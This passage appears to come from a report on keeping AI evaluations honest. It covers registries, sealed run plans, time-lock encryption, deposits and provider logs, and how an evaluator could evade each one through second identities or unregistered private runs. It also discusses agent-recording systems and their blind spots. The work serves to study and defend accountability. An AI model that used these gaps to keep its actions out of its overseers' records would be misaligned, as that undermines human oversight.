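A registry can assign and sign a number for each evaluator's entries. An evaluator who opens entry A-5 then also reveals that four earlier entries exist, and the verifier doesn't have to scan a whole log as a monitor does. An evaluator can restart the count at 1 by registering under a second name. The registry can make this harder by checking who owns each account, or by also numbering the entries for each model, so that everyone who tests the same model shares one series. Numbering doesn't reveal tests that were never registered, so if an evaluator runs seven tests on a private machine and registers only the eighth, the series contains one entry and no gaps.

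Numbering shows how many entries exist, but not how many there should be. To record the expected number, the evaluator can seal a list of all planned runs before the first one starts, leaving the number of runs in plain text. If the list has five runs, the final report must account for all five, including any that crashed.

When most results have to stay private, a beacon can pick which ones the evaluator opens. NoCherry suggests this for collections such as exam questions and reports of software flaws, and notes that if the owner can't produce a selected item, the gap is visible. If five of 100 runs are embarrassing and the beacon picks 20, the chance that it picks at least one of the five is 68%. This doesn't prevent an evaluator from sealing a second list under another identity and showing whichever went better, or from rehearsing on a private machine and listing only the settings that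 worked.

The evaluator can also claim indefinitely that it will open a commitment later. To prevent this, each entry can state an opening date in plain text, and software can publish a daily list of missed openings. The opening date should be a calendar date, because outsiders can't check a deadline that depends on a private event. But if the evaluator used a second identity, the list would name an account that nobody connects with the evaluator. A run on a private machine has no entry, so it would never appear on the list.

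Time-lock encryption lets others open the record without the evaluator's help. Bittensor uses it for its validators' scores. The method relies on the signature that drand's nodes publish for each round. Let G be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and s the secret that the nodes share. Their public key is P = sG, and their signature for round T is σ = sH(T), where H turns the round number into another point. The method also needs a pairing, a function e for which e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab).

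1. The evaluator picks a random number k and calculates K = e(P, H(T))^k.
2. It encrypts the record with a key derived from K, and publishes the ciphertext together with U = kG.
3. When round T arrives, the nodes publish σ. Anyone can now calculate e(U, σ), which equals K, and decrypt the record.

Both expressions equal e(G, H(T))^(sk), but before the round, only someone who knows k or s can calculate it. The evaluator can't prevent the opening, though it could have encrypted nonsense, which readers should count as a failure. Somebody else has to store the full ciphertext, because if a log holds only its digest, the evaluator can withhold the ciphertext. If enough nodes collude, they can open the record early, and if drand shuts down before round T, the record may never open. An older method, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, doesn't need such a service. Instead,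 someone has to decrypt the message with a long calculation that can't be split among computers, so the opening time depends on the speed of their machine.

If an evaluator pays a deposit for each commitment and gets it back only after a valid opening, hiding a result costs money. Ethereum Foundation's *on anti pre revelation games* (2015) assumes that players in commit-reveal games can't withdraw their deposits for a long period. The deposit also has to exceed what the evaluator gains by hiding a result. With the 83% model, a cheating evaluator needs about four sealed plans on average to get one pass, and so forfeits about three deposits. At $10,000 each, the loss is about $30,000, which is probably much less than a delayed release would cost a large developer. A small laboratory, however, might struggle to pay even one deposit.

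Second identities are less useful against these last two methods. The Ethereum post points out that a player can bet anonymously and pass for a stranger, and an evaluator could likewise pay deposits under other names. But it would have to open the failed plans to get the money back, and time-locked plans open anyway. Each plan has to name the model and the test, or the evaluator couldn't have used it if the model had passed. So a verifier who searches the opened records for that model will find all eight plans, whoever's name is on them. An evaluator can still defeat both methods by running the test on a private machine, because a run it never sealed has no ciphertext to open and no deposit to lose.

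### Why a log can't prove that it is complete

Inclusion and consistency proofs can show that nobody removed entries from the log, but not that the evaluator entered every run. If an evaluator runs a test fifty times and logs one run, the log is byte for byte the same as if there had been only that run, so no calculation on the log can tell the two cases apart.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) states this limit in *NovaFabric*. NovaFabric is software that records what an AI agent does, such as its calls to models and tools. It signs each record, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp and adds the record to an append-only log. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. But the guarantees assume that the recording software observes the agent faithfully, that the machine storing the events doesn't selectively drop any, and that whoever holds the signing key is honest. Later checks will not detect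 a false record signed by the key holder.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody cheats. NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its local storage is full, so that recording never stalls the agent or makes it fail. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected model call and every tool call made through one common protocol. But its average completeness score across all the expected kinds of evidence was 0.652, mainly because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

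### Records that the evaluator doesn't control

Only a record made by someone else can expose an unlogged run. If an independent laboratory tests a model over the internet, the model's provider can log every request. Five planned runs of 200 questions should produce about 1,000 requests, plus a few repeats after errors. If the provider has logged 10,000, the laboratory needs to explain the difference. The provider could also search all its customers' requests for the test questions. This would expose a second account, but it would intrude on customers' privacy.

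Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a provider that stores questions through this kind of logging may train on them. The risk is smaller for an evaluator who uses new questions for each official test.

Outsiders would still have to trust the provider's count. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's Notarized Agents design, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt and publishes it, encrypted, in a log with independent witnesses. The agent's owner can then reconstruct what the agent did without trusting the agent or its operator. In an AI evaluation, the model provider could number such receipts consecutively for each customer, and the laboratory could open them for a verifier.

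Provider logs are little help when a developer tests its own model, because the developer keeps both the logs and the evaluation records. They don't exist for a model that anyone can download and run privately. Computing bills are too coarse to replace the logs, since 200 questions to a small model can cost as little as 12 cents.

Controlling access to the test works in these cases too. NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that it keeps secret from the companies, often even after the test. Truong and colleagues present this as a way to stop companies from tuning their software to the test, but it also lets NIST know how often it tested each product. An organisation that holds the test questions can publish such a count. It can't count practice runs on similar questions, but these matter less if it draws new questions for the official test.

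Arena's operator also has a complete list of the tests on its site, because every private variant needs votes from its users. Singh and colleagues could count some of these tests from outside only because Arena showed the anonymous models to ordinary visitors. The operator could publish, next to each score, how many variants the developer had tested first, so outsiders would no longer have to guess.
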